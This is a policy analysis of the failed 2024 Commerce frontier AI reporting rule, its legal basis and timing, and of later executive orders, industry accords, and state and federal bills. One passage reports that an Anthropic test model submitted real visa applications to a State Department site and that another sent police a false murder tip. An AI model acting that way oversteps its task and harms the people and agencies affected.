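The preamble listed the dangers Commerce most wanted information about: help with biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. But the proposal did not require any tests, so a developer that had never checked whether its model could help make a weapon would have had no result to report. BIS also could not have used the rule to stop a training run or a release.

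BIS would have kept the answers confidential, as the Defense Production Act requires unless the president finds that secrecy would harm the national defense.

### How the proposal differed from the executive order

In Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, President Biden told Commerce to collect this information, but the order could not itself bind companies. Commerce first did so through a mandatory survey, which it sent on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. The proposed rule would have replaced this one-time survey with an ongoing reporting requirement.

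| | Order and January 2024 survey | September 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | An instruction to Commerce, carried out by survey | A new section of the Code of Federal Regulations |
| Who had to respond | Companies that Commerce picked out | Anyone over a threshold, without being asked |
| How often | One survey, though the order called for reports "on an ongoing basis" | Every quarter |
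| Training threshold | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^26 operations, with biological models left to a separate survey |
| Cluster threshold | 10^20 operations per second, networked above 100 gigabits per second, in one data center | 10^20 operations per second, networked above 300 gigabits per second, with no single-site condition |

The change from a survey to a rule mattered most for durability, because a final rule would have stayed in the regulations until someone removed it, while the survey ended once companies had answered it.

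### The 448 days between the order and the inauguration

| Date | Event | Days since the order | Days until the inauguration |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs the order | 0 | 448 |
| January 26, 2024 | Commerce sends the survey | 88 | 360 |
| August 16, 2024 | The lookback window opens | 291 | 157 |
| September 11, 2024 | Commerce publishes the proposal | 317 | 131 |
| October 11, 2024 | Comments close | 347 | 101 |
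| November 5, 2024 | Election day | 372 | 76 |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump takes office | 448 | 0 |

Commerce used 71 percent of the available time before it published a proposal. It spent some of that time on the survey, which it treated as a pilot for the rule.

The remaining 131 days would barely have been enough to publish a final rule. A 30-day comment period, a White House review of average length (78 days) and the usual 17-day gap before publication add up to 125 days. The final rule would have been published on January 14, 2025, if Commerce had needed no time to read the comments and revise the text. With the usual 30-day wait, it would have taken effect on February 13, and the new administration could have postponed it under the freeze memo.

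Commerce published the proposal on September 11, 26 days after the lookback window opened. Any final version would have fallen inside the window, so Congress could have overturned it no matter how quickly Commerce finished the rule.

### Whether the Defense Production Act was enough

Commerce relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to enforce or administer the act. The section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. President Obama delegated the power to Commerce in a 2012 order, and BIS uses it for surveys of critical industries.

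Critics argue that a power to study an industry does not support a permanent reporting duty, because a study has a defined subject and an end. The proposed reports had no end date, and the questions "may not be limited to" the four listed topics. Under Section 705, officials are also supposed to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they begin, which is hard to do when the questions have not been written.

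Critics also argue that the rule doesn't fit the purpose of the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the act in 1950 so that the country could produce what its defense required, whereas tests of whether a chatbot helps people make pathogens look like a matter of public safety. On this view, Commerce was using an old law to start regulating a new technology, which is the kind of move the Supreme Court rejected in *West Virginia v. EPA*.

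Commerce had a good argument that it could require recurring reports. The act allows the president to "require such reports and the keeping of such records" by regulation, and that wording fits a recurring duty at least as well as a single survey. The section says the power "includes" industry studies, so it is not limited to them. Congress also let the president decide "in his discretion" what is necessary or appropriate, and courts still respect an express grant of discretion after *Loper Bright*.

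Commerce deliberately tied each topic to defense. It wanted to know how many companies could supply advanced models, whether the models were reliable enough to build into military equipment, whether an enemy could disable or steal them, and whether hostile groups could use them to make weapons. The act's definition of national defense includes homeland security, which helps justify the last question. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) quotes Under Secretary Alan Estevez presenting the rule as a continuation of the bureau's long history of industrial surveys.

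A court would probably have accepted the reports on clusters, which would have covered much the same kind of facts as an ordinary industrial survey. The fourth topic, a catch-all for anything about safety and reliability, was the most vulnerable to a legal challenge. The comparison with *West Virginia* seems weaker, since EPA had claimed the power to change how the country generates electricity, while Commerce was requesting information. No court ruled on these questions because Commerce never issued a final rule.

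### A power that keeps expiring

Most of the Defense Production Act expires on a date set by Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four sections that are exempt from expiry, and the survey power is not one of them.

The power has lapsed once since the proposal, expiring on September 30, 2025. Congress restored it on November 12 through *Public Law 119-37* (2025), but only until January 30, 2026. The annual defense act of December 2025 extended it to September 30, 2026. A stopgap funding law then extended it to December 11, 2026, according to the text in the Congressional Record (2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the president signed that law on September 2.

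So the survey power was still in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire within days. The next funding bill could extend it again, as the last one did. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated December 8, would fund agencies until March 19, 2027.

Congress has usually renewed the act eventually. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years, the longer of which ran from October 1990 to August 1991. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41–0 for a longer renewal, which would extend the act to September 30, 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Senate had no matching bill as of August. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors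 will have to reintroduce it.

These dates are a weakness for a reporting rule. If Commerce had finished the rule, the notification due on October 15, 2025 would have fallen during the lapse, and a developer could have argued that nobody had the power to demand it. The notification due on January 15, 2027 would have the same problem if Congress let the act expire on December 11. Each renewal also gives opponents a chance to narrow the survey power by amending a bill that Congress feels it has to pass, so they wouldn't need votes for a separate bill against the rule.

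### What commenters wanted

Business groups mostly objected to the quarterly schedule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote that the Commerce Department had not justified quarterly reporting and asked for annual reports. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, supported the order's aim of balancing security with innovation but warned that quarterly reports would place "significant operational burdens" on developers.

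That burden looks small by Commerce's own estimate, which was that all the companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours a quarter. The estimate could easily be too low, since BIS had not written its questions and could ask as many as it liked. But even several times as many hours would be minor for a company able to pay for a training run of 10^26 operations.

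Annual reports would also have weakened the rule more than the Chamber suggested in its letter. Under the proposal, developers would have reported their plans for the next six months. A developer reporting once a year could decide in the seventh month to train a large model, then finish and release it before its next report was due. Annual reports would have needed to cover plans further ahead, or developers would have needed to give extra notice of sudden changes of plan.

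Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. Computing power is a rough guide to danger, because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. A fixed threshold can therefore miss dangerous models while catching harmless ones. Commerce had said it would update its thresholds, as the order required, but each update would have taken further work.

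Chaudhry (2024) called for a stronger rule in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. He asked for fuller quarterly reports on red-team tests and safety practices, and proposed a confidential channel for workers at AI companies and a registry of large collections of chips.

Commerce could have accepted some of these requests much more easily than others. It had asked for comments on how often companies should report, how the data should be stored and where the thresholds should be set, so changing any of these in the final rule would very likely have counted as a logical outgrowth of the proposal. Adding a worker channel or a chip registry would probably have required a second proposal and at least another 30 days of comment. With 101 days left when comments closed, the changes Commerce had time to make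 were mostly the ones industry wanted.

### What happened after the order was revoked

The rule was still only a proposal ten days after the election, according to the copy used for *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AI policy database AGORA. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, and the freeze memo put the proposal on hold. Three days later, he ordered agencies to review everything they had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his AI policy.

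Because the rule was only a proposal, Commerce had nothing to repeal. It could publish a withdrawal notice, mark the proposal as withdrawn in the Unified Agenda or stop work on it, with little legal difference among the three. Commerce does not have to finish a rule listed in the agenda, and it can propose a rule again after removing it from the list.

Trump's revocation removed the instruction to write the rule but not Commerce's authority to collect the information, which came from the Defense Production Act and Obama's 2012 delegation. The Congressional Research Service still described that delegation as operative in August 2026. As long as the act has not expired, a Commerce secretary could propose nearly the same text without a new executive order.

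### The cloud customer proposal

Commerce had proposed a related rule much earlier, on January 29, 2024. It would have made American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who used rented computing power to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. It aimed to stop foreign adversaries from renting computing power that they could not buy.

| | Cloud customer proposal | Reporting rule |
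|---|---|---|
| Published | January 29, 2024 | September 11, 2024 |
| Days before the lookback window opened | 200 | None (26 days after) |
| Comments closed | April 29, 2024 | October 11, 2024 |
| Who would report | Cloud providers, about their foreign customers | Developers and cluster owners, about themselves |
| Main legal basis | Emergency economic powers, under an order Trump signed in January 2021 and Biden expanded | Defense Production Act |

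The cloud proposal had 109 days between the close of comments and the opening of the window, and its original legal basis was an order that Trump had signed on his last full day in office in 2021. Commerce still hadn't finished the rule by January 2025. It was a bigger job than the reporting rule, since providers would have had to build identity checks for all their foreign customers, while the reporting rule began with emails from a handful of companies. Even so, the comparison suggests not putting too much weight on the date of a proposal, because an early start protects a rule only if the agency also finishes early.

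### What Commerce could have done differently

Spring 2024 was already late to propose the rule. To finish by August 16, Commerce would have had to propose it by April 13, 125 days earlier, and that schedule leaves no time for revising the text. Allowing 60 days to deal with the comments moves the date to February 13, only 18 days after Commerce sent the survey it wanted to learn from. If the White House had reviewed the rule in 30 days instead of 78, as it might have done for a priority, Commerce could have proposed it on April 1, spent 48 days on the comments and published the final version on August 4.

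Neither Congress nor the freeze memo would have blocked that rule. Developers would have sent their first notifications in October 2024, and BIS would probably have had its first full set of answers by the end of the year. The second notifications would have arrived five days before the inauguration.

After that, the rule's design would have made it easy to weaken. Under the proposed text, a company owed BIS detailed answers only after BIS had sent it questions. New leaders could have left the rule in place, received the quarterly emails and never sent any questions. GAO would then have had no announcement to judge, unlike with the AI Diffusion Rule.

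Commerce could have issued an interim final rule sooner and taken comments afterwards. Regulations under the Defense Production Act follow the act's own procedure, which requires at least 30 days of comment but lets an agency postpone that step for a temporary regulation in urgent circumstances. If Commerce had issued such a rule in January 2024 instead of the survey, the rule would have come about 200 days before the window opened. Urgency would have been difficult to prove, because Commerce could get the same information immediately by survey, and did. A court that rejected the claim of urgency would have struck the rule down, though Commerce could have proposed it again.

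Issuing an interim rule in September 2024 would have been the worst of these options. Companies would have filed two notifications before the inauguration, but Congress could have cancelled the rule in 2025 and triggered the reissue ban, as it did with the cryptocurrency reporting rule. Congress might not have done so, though, since it did not cancel the AI Diffusion Rule.

A narrower rule, asking only for the location and computing power of large clusters and for reports on the security of model weights, would have been easier to defend in court because those requirements are the closest to an ordinary industrial survey. They also concern theft by foreign governments, and several rules from that winter with a similar purpose survived the change of president. A narrower rule proposed in September would still have fallen inside the window for Congress to cancel it. But if Congress had done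 so, the ban on similar rules would have covered fewer requirements, and a later administration could still have required reports on safety tests.

| Alternative | Freeze memo | Congress in 2025 | Courts | New leadership at Commerce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal by about April 1, 2024, final in early August | No threat, already in effect | Too late for the fast track | Objection to the survey power | Could stop asking questions, or repeal |
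| Interim final rule, January 2024 | No threat, already in effect | Too late for the fast track | Same objection, plus weak grounds for urgency | Could stop asking questions, or repeal |
| Interim final rule, September 2024 | No threat, already in effect | Could cancel it and trigger the ban | Same objection, plus weak grounds for urgency | Could stop asking questions, or repeal |
| Narrower rule proposed in September 2024, final in January 2025 | Could postpone it if it was not yet in effect | Could cancel it, but with less reason to | Stronger legal basis | Might keep it |
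| What Commerce did | Stopped the proposal | Nothing to cancel | Nothing to challenge | Needed to do nothing |

Commerce could easily have fixed the weakness in the last column by listing the questions in the regulation itself and setting a calendar date for answering them. Companies would then have had to answer whether or not BIS asked, and a new administration would have had to announce that it was waiving the reports or take comment on a repeal.

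## Executive orders, company agreements and statutes compared with rules

Since dropping the reporting rule, the federal government has dealt with frontier developers mainly through executive orders and voluntary agreements, which a president can put in place in days. California and New York have passed statutes.

| | Time to make | Who must obey | What undoes it | Can a later administration bring it back? |
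|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Days or weeks | Federal agencies, and companies only where a statute gives the president power over them | Another order | Yes, at once |
| Agreement with companies | Weeks | Whoever signs, usually without penalties | Either side walking away | Only if the companies agree again |
| Agency rule | At least eight to ten months, often years | Everyone the rule covers | Repeal, a court, Congress or non-enforcement | Usually, unless Congress cancelled it |
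| Statute | Months to many years | Everyone the law covers, including the agency | Another statute, a court or non-enforcement | Only Congress can |

A president can revoke an executive order without giving reasons, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to the president. Congress can't use the Congressional Review Act against an executive order, because that act covers agency rules.

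### How long executive orders last

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), political scientist Sharece Thrower's study of executive orders issued between 1937 and 2013, found that an order is more likely to be revoked when the sitting president is ideologically distant from the one who signed it. Reversals have since tended to become faster and larger. On January 20, 2025, Trump rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in a single document.

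Averages say little about an order on a contested subject, so the record on AI and related technology is more useful here.

| Order | Signed by | What happened under the next president |
|---|---|---|
| Federal AI research and standards, February 2019 | Trump | Biden kept it |
| Principles for federal agencies' own use of AI, December 2020 | Trump | Biden kept it |
| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers, January 2021 | Trump | Biden kept and expanded it |
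| AI safety (Executive Order 14110), October 2023 | Biden | Trump revoked it on his first day |
| Bulk transfers of sensitive data, February 2024 | Biden | Trump kept it |
| AI data centers on federal land, January 2025 | Biden | Trump revoked it after six months |

Four of the six orders survived a change of party. Of those four, two target foreign adversaries and two mostly concern the government's own work. The only order that asked American AI developers to account for their safety lasted 448 days. Six orders are a small sample, but they fit the pattern among the technology rules of January 2025, whose survival depended more on political support than on legal form.

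### The June 2026 order on frontier models

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026, 498 days after he revoked Biden's order. The new order gave agencies 60 days to do two things.

The first was to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

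The second was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps to choose these partners. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order also rules out using this section to create any mandatory license or approval for new models.

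An earlier draft asked for 90 days. The White House shelved that version about two weeks before the signing, after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Mythos, a model Anthropic had called too dangerous to release publicly, helped prompt the draft, according to Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026).

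Most of what companies need to know about the arrangement is not public. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote on October 13 that the administration had not yet released the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. He calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, which seems to conflict with the order's ban on mandatory licenses. The description would fit if companies felt unable to refuse, but the order sets no penalty for refusing.

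The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It also finds no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It proposes that the standards be assessed by federally funded research centers, which don't depend on developers' money. It also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish criteria for partners.

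### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an accord with leaders of several AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised to adopt strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to review the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into laws and regulations.

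Supporters argue that this leaves companies room to innovate while they improve safety. Critics told Rugaber and colleagues that the language was vague and relied too much on self-policing, and the companies were already taking some of the promised steps.

The White House released an executive order on the same day, but it did much less. *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (The News International, 2026) says the order renames AI "super intelligence" across federal agencies. Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to stress that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

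Agreements with companies can outlast a president. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, test their models before release. The Trump administration removed "safety" from the institute's name in 2025, but the testing continued. The government and the companies still wanted it, and there was no rule for opponents to challenge. However, a company can stop cooperating if it changes its mind, and new developers that haven't signed an agreement have no obligation to allow testing.

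A signer that breaks a public promise runs some legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a false claim to have hired an independent auditor might qualify. Whether the FTC acted would depend on who ran it, and a company could avoid the risk by announcing that it was leaving the accord.

### Mandatory incident reporting

In early October 2026 Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first public action was to demand that AI companies report incidents.

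In late September, Anthropic discovered that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a real State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. The State Department processed none of them. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was meant to fill out a practice form, which failed to load. Another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

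On October 9 the task force told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders said in a statement to Axios, reproduced in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The statement sets no penalty, cites no law, and does not define "incident" or "immediately". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the directive a rare effort by this administration to exert more power over AI developers.

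The White House calls the duty mandatory, but a statement from a task force can't by itself bind a private company. The government could back it up in at least three ways:

- Commerce could send companies a survey under the Defense Production Act, as it did in January 2024, if that power doesn't expire on December 11.
- The FTC, whose chairman Andrew Ferguson helps lead the task force, could order companies to file special reports under the FTC Act.
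- Federal agencies could write incident reporting into their contracts with AI companies, though this would reach only the companies that sell to them.

None of the three would need a notice-and-comment rule. A survey also doesn't need White House paperwork clearance if it goes to fewer than ten companies, and that might be enough to cover every leading American developer.

The task force had not built a reporting system when it made its demand. It adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends on February 12, 2027, and put the Pentagon official Emil Michael in charge of designing the system. According to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules. The next day, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published voluntary practices for responding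 to incidents.

The administration is also unsure how hard to press companies that report. In mid-October, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety. A month later, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the task force was recommending that agencies ease liability so that companies would disclose more. Agencies can promise lighter penalties of their own, but companies would need an act of Congress to protect them from private lawsuits and state prosecutions.

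### What a new president could do on the first day

None of these measures went through public comment, but AI companies helped design the review framework and negotiated the accord.

| Measure | Published? | What a new president could do on January 20, 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Yes, in the Federal Register | Revoke it |
| Review framework under that order | Not by mid-October 2026 | End it, keep it or make it stricter |
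| September 29 order on terminology | The White House released it that day | Revoke it |
| Accord with companies | Yes, Trump posted it online | Ignore it, though companies could keep their auditors |
| Incident reporting demand | As a statement to the press | Withdraw it or stop asking for reports |

Any of these choices would be hard to challenge in court, because a challenger would have to show an injury from the loss of a voluntary scheme.

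A new president could also strengthen the measures just as quickly.

### The case for and against informal measures

The main argument for these instruments is speed, since a government that learns of a dangerous model can't always wait for a rule to take effect. The task force made its demand on the day Anthropic contacted it, while a reporting rule proposed that day could hardly have taken effect before the summer of 2027.

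Informal measures are also easier to update. Changing the computing threshold in a final reporting rule would have required another rulemaking, but the NSA can change its threshold at any time. The NSA also tests what a model can do, which answers the objection that computing power is a poor guide to danger.

A third argument is that companies share more when they don't fear punishment. Anthropic told the government about the visa applications before the task force demanded reports. But the first application dated from May, and the company didn't find the problem until late September. Developers can't report a problem they haven't noticed under either a voluntary scheme or a rule, though a rule could require them to look for problems.

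The main objection is that a company faces no penalty for refusing. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that only robust liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Secrecy is another weakness, because outsiders who don't know the threshold can't tell whether the government applied it fairly or waived it for a favored company.

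Informal measures also leave less behind for the next administration. Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence* reports that when Trump signed the June order, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained of "the need to redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year". Warner's comparison is partly unfair, since the June order concentrates on cyberattacks and does not compel reports. But the government did lose a source of information about models during the 16-month gap, a period of rapid progress.

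The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues instead that the June order builds significant institutions even though it is voluntary in form. Staff with clearances, a working set of tests and a habit of sharing models could outlast the order that created them. The AI Safety Institute, for example, survived the revocation of Executive Order 14110.

An informal measure can also be reissued after it is cancelled. If a president cancels the reporting demand in 2029, a president in 2033 can restore it word for word, which might not be possible with a rule that Congress had cancelled.

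### What a statute changes

A statute can give an agency firm authority. If Congress passed a law telling Commerce to collect reports from developers of models above a stated threshold, the department would no longer have to rely on the Defense Production Act. Under *Loper Bright*, courts would still interpret the law independently, but they would have less ambiguity to resolve.

Congress can also write duties into a statute, which companies must then follow even if no agency issues a rule. Neither a freeze memo nor the Congressional Review Act applies to such duties, but a president can still decline to enforce them. In April 2024 Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025. Three days later Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he extended the pause several times. Congress could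 guard against this in an AI law by letting state attorneys general enforce the law too.

If a law needs a rule to work, the deadline for issuing that rule matters a great deal. Suppose Congress passes a frontier reporting law on June 30, 2027 and gives Commerce a fixed time to issue the final rule. The table compares three possible deadlines with the lookback windows that opened between June 13 and August 21 before the last three changes of president.

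| Time allowed | Rule due | Days to make it | Exposure to the next Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | March 30, 2028 | 274 | Outside the window on all three calendars |
| 12 months | June 30, 2028 | 366 | Inside it on the 2016 calendar only |
| 18 months | December 30, 2028 | 549 | Inside it on all three |

A period of 18 months would put a technical rule at the greatest risk, even though it sounds prudent. Nine months is barely long enough for the ordinary rulemaking steps. Congress could ease the problem by letting Commerce issue an interim final rule.

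Agencies often miss deadlines, and a lawsuit to enforce one can produce a rule at a bad time. Congress has sometimes used a stronger device called a hammer, a default requirement in the statute that takes effect if the agency is late. In 1984 it passed a law that would automatically ban burying any hazardous waste for which EPA had not set treatment standards by May 1990. An AI law could require developers to file reports in a simple default format until Commerce finished its rule.

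### The bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sponsored the bill closest to a mandatory federal regime. It would require the Energy Department to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, and Hawley wants its reporting and monitoring to be compulsory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced in September 2025, the bill gave the department 90 days to start the program, fined developers at least $1 million a day for not participating, and ended the program after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If that version became law in mid-2027, the program would start that year and run through the 2028 and 2032 elections.

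Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 to protect AI company employees who report dangers. Ted Cruz, also a Republican senator, proposed letting AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules, renewable for up to ten years. Under a law like Cruz's, a rule could stay in force while the White House excused individual companies from it.

Bills that don't pass by early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses, but they will need at least four Republican senators to end debate on most bills, and they will usually need Trump's signature. On September 29 Trump promised not to limit AI development or support "guardrails", hours before he signed an accord that mentions future regulation.

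A law that made the accord's audits mandatory would probably have the best chance of passing, since Trump and several of the companies have already accepted its substance. Sponsors could attach it to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defense act. Their strongest bargaining chip may be a federal override of state AI laws, which companies badly want and many Democrats oppose.

### California and New York

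Two states have put reporting duties into statutes, so no president can revoke them.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Commerce proposed. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. These larger developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

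New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The act gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident, sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

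These laws cover much of what Commerce wanted to know, but they leave gaps. California's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so Anthropic's visa applications would probably not have counted. Reports under California's law go to an emergency agency, which has less expertise in national security than the federal government and no power to make a developer share classified findings.

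State elections can affect how state laws are enforced. California's next governor, who takes office in January 2027, can't repeal SB 53 by executive order, but the separately elected attorney general could choose not to enforce it.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House voted to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban in July, before either state had enacted its law. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, directed Commerce to list the laws it considered most burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with those laws. It also directed the FCC to consider a federal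 reporting standard that would override state ones.

An executive order can't cancel a state law. The task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, for instance because it burdens commerce between states or forces companies to speak. The FCC would need authority from Congress over AI developers, and it is doubtful that it has this authority. A new president could revoke the order in January 2029 and drop the lawsuits, though any court rulings against the states would remain.

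Congress has a much stronger tool because it can override state laws directly. Companies argue that they shouldn't have to follow 50 sets of rules and that a single federal standard would be clearer. Defenders of the state laws answer that the two statutes are similar enough for companies to follow both, and that there is no equivalent federal requirement to replace them.

The design of any federal override of state AI laws would decide how well reporting duties survive elections. If Congress bars states from regulating frontier models and leaves the federal requirements to a Commerce rule, a new president could delay the rule or stop enforcing it. Developers would then not have to report to anyone, because the bar on state laws would still apply. California's law lets the state accept compliance with an equally strict federal standard in place of its own incident reports, but requires it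 to withdraw that acceptance if the federal standard no longer qualifies. Congress could do something similar by overriding state reporting laws only while a federal duty is in force and the government is enforcing it.

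## A timetable for a frontier AI rule before January 2029

Trump cannot run again, so a new president will take office on January 20, 2029. To avoid the next Congress's fast-track review, a frontier AI rule has to reach Congress before the lookback window opens. The last three windows before a change of president opened between June 13 and August 21, so May 31, 2028 is a reasonable target, though it leaves a margin of only 13 days if the window opens as early as it did in 2016.

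For the Commerce Department to issue a reporting rule like the one it proposed in 2024, under the same Defense Production Act power, Congress would have to keep renewing the act and the administration would have to want the rule. The administration may not want it, since Trump still opposed regulation in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). His administration has since moved some way toward oversight. Its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

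### Counting back from May 31, 2028

A careful schedule allows nine months for drafting, 90 days for each of the two OIRA reviews, 60 days for public comment and six months for answering the comments. In the last column of the table, work instead starts on January 4, 2027 and proceeds at the pace of the 2024 proposal, which Commerce published 317 days after Biden's order. The dates are not adjusted for weekends or holidays.

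| Step | Careful schedule | January 2027 start, at the 2024 pace |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce starts drafting | July 5, 2026 | January 4, 2027 |
| The proposal goes to OIRA | April 5, 2027 | Some time within the 317 days |
| Commerce publishes the proposal | July 4, 2027 | November 17, 2027 |
| Comments close | September 2, 2027 | January 16, 2028 |
| The final draft goes to OIRA | March 2, 2028 | March 2, 2028, if OIRA still gets 90 days |
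| Commerce publishes the rule and sends it to Congress | May 31, 2028 | May 31, 2028 |

Commerce should have begun in mid-2026 to follow the careful schedule, or around June 1 with the usual 17-day gap before each publication.

The January schedule leaves 136 days after comments close, half the 272 days that the careful schedule allows for the same steps. If OIRA takes its 90 days, 46 remain, and the publication gap reduces that to 29 days for Commerce to read the comments, revise the rule and write its replies.

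### What Commerce would have to cut

Cutting the time for replying to comments is the obvious way to shorten the schedule, and it carries the most legal risk. After *Ohio v. EPA*, a court can pause a rule because the agency gave an inadequate answer to one serious comment. AI companies and their trade groups would probably file long technical comments, and 29 days is very little time to answer them.

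Commerce could ask OIRA to finish the second review in 30 days, which would free 60 days. Companies can't sue over a short OIRA review, because the executive order behind it gives them no right to. But the economic analysis tends to be poorer when reviews are short. Commerce could also cut the comment period from 60 days to 30, as it did in 2024, and a court might accept that for a narrow rule. With both cuts, Commerce would have 119 days, or about four months, to answer comments after allowing for the publication gap.

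Drafting faster would carry less legal risk than any of these cuts, because judges don't review how long an agency took to write a proposal. The careful schedule still works from a January start if the proposal reaches OIRA by April 5, 2027, which gives Commerce 91 days. That is feasible because the department already has its 2024 text. But in those three months it would also have to fix that text's weaknesses, including a threshold from 2023 and a system in which companies owe detailed answers only if officials send them questions.

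Meeting the May target would protect the rule from the next Congress, but would protect it much less in court. A typical challenge filed in the D.C. Circuit would end around July 2029, so the new administration would decide whether to defend the rule. To get a ruling before the inauguration, Commerce would have to issue the final rule by about November 2027. At the 2024 pace, it would only be publishing the proposed rule by then.

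### A statute passed in late 2027

Congress could give the rule a firmer legal basis, but bills move slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, and none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Hashim and colleagues count three serious frontier AI bills as of early December, all of which would create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

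The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would set 180-day deadlines for three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks and licensing for outside auditors, according to a summary from its Democratic sponsor (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, 2026). If it became law on December 15, 2027, those rules would be due by June 12, 2028, one day earlier in the calendar than the lookback window's opening in 2016, on June 13.

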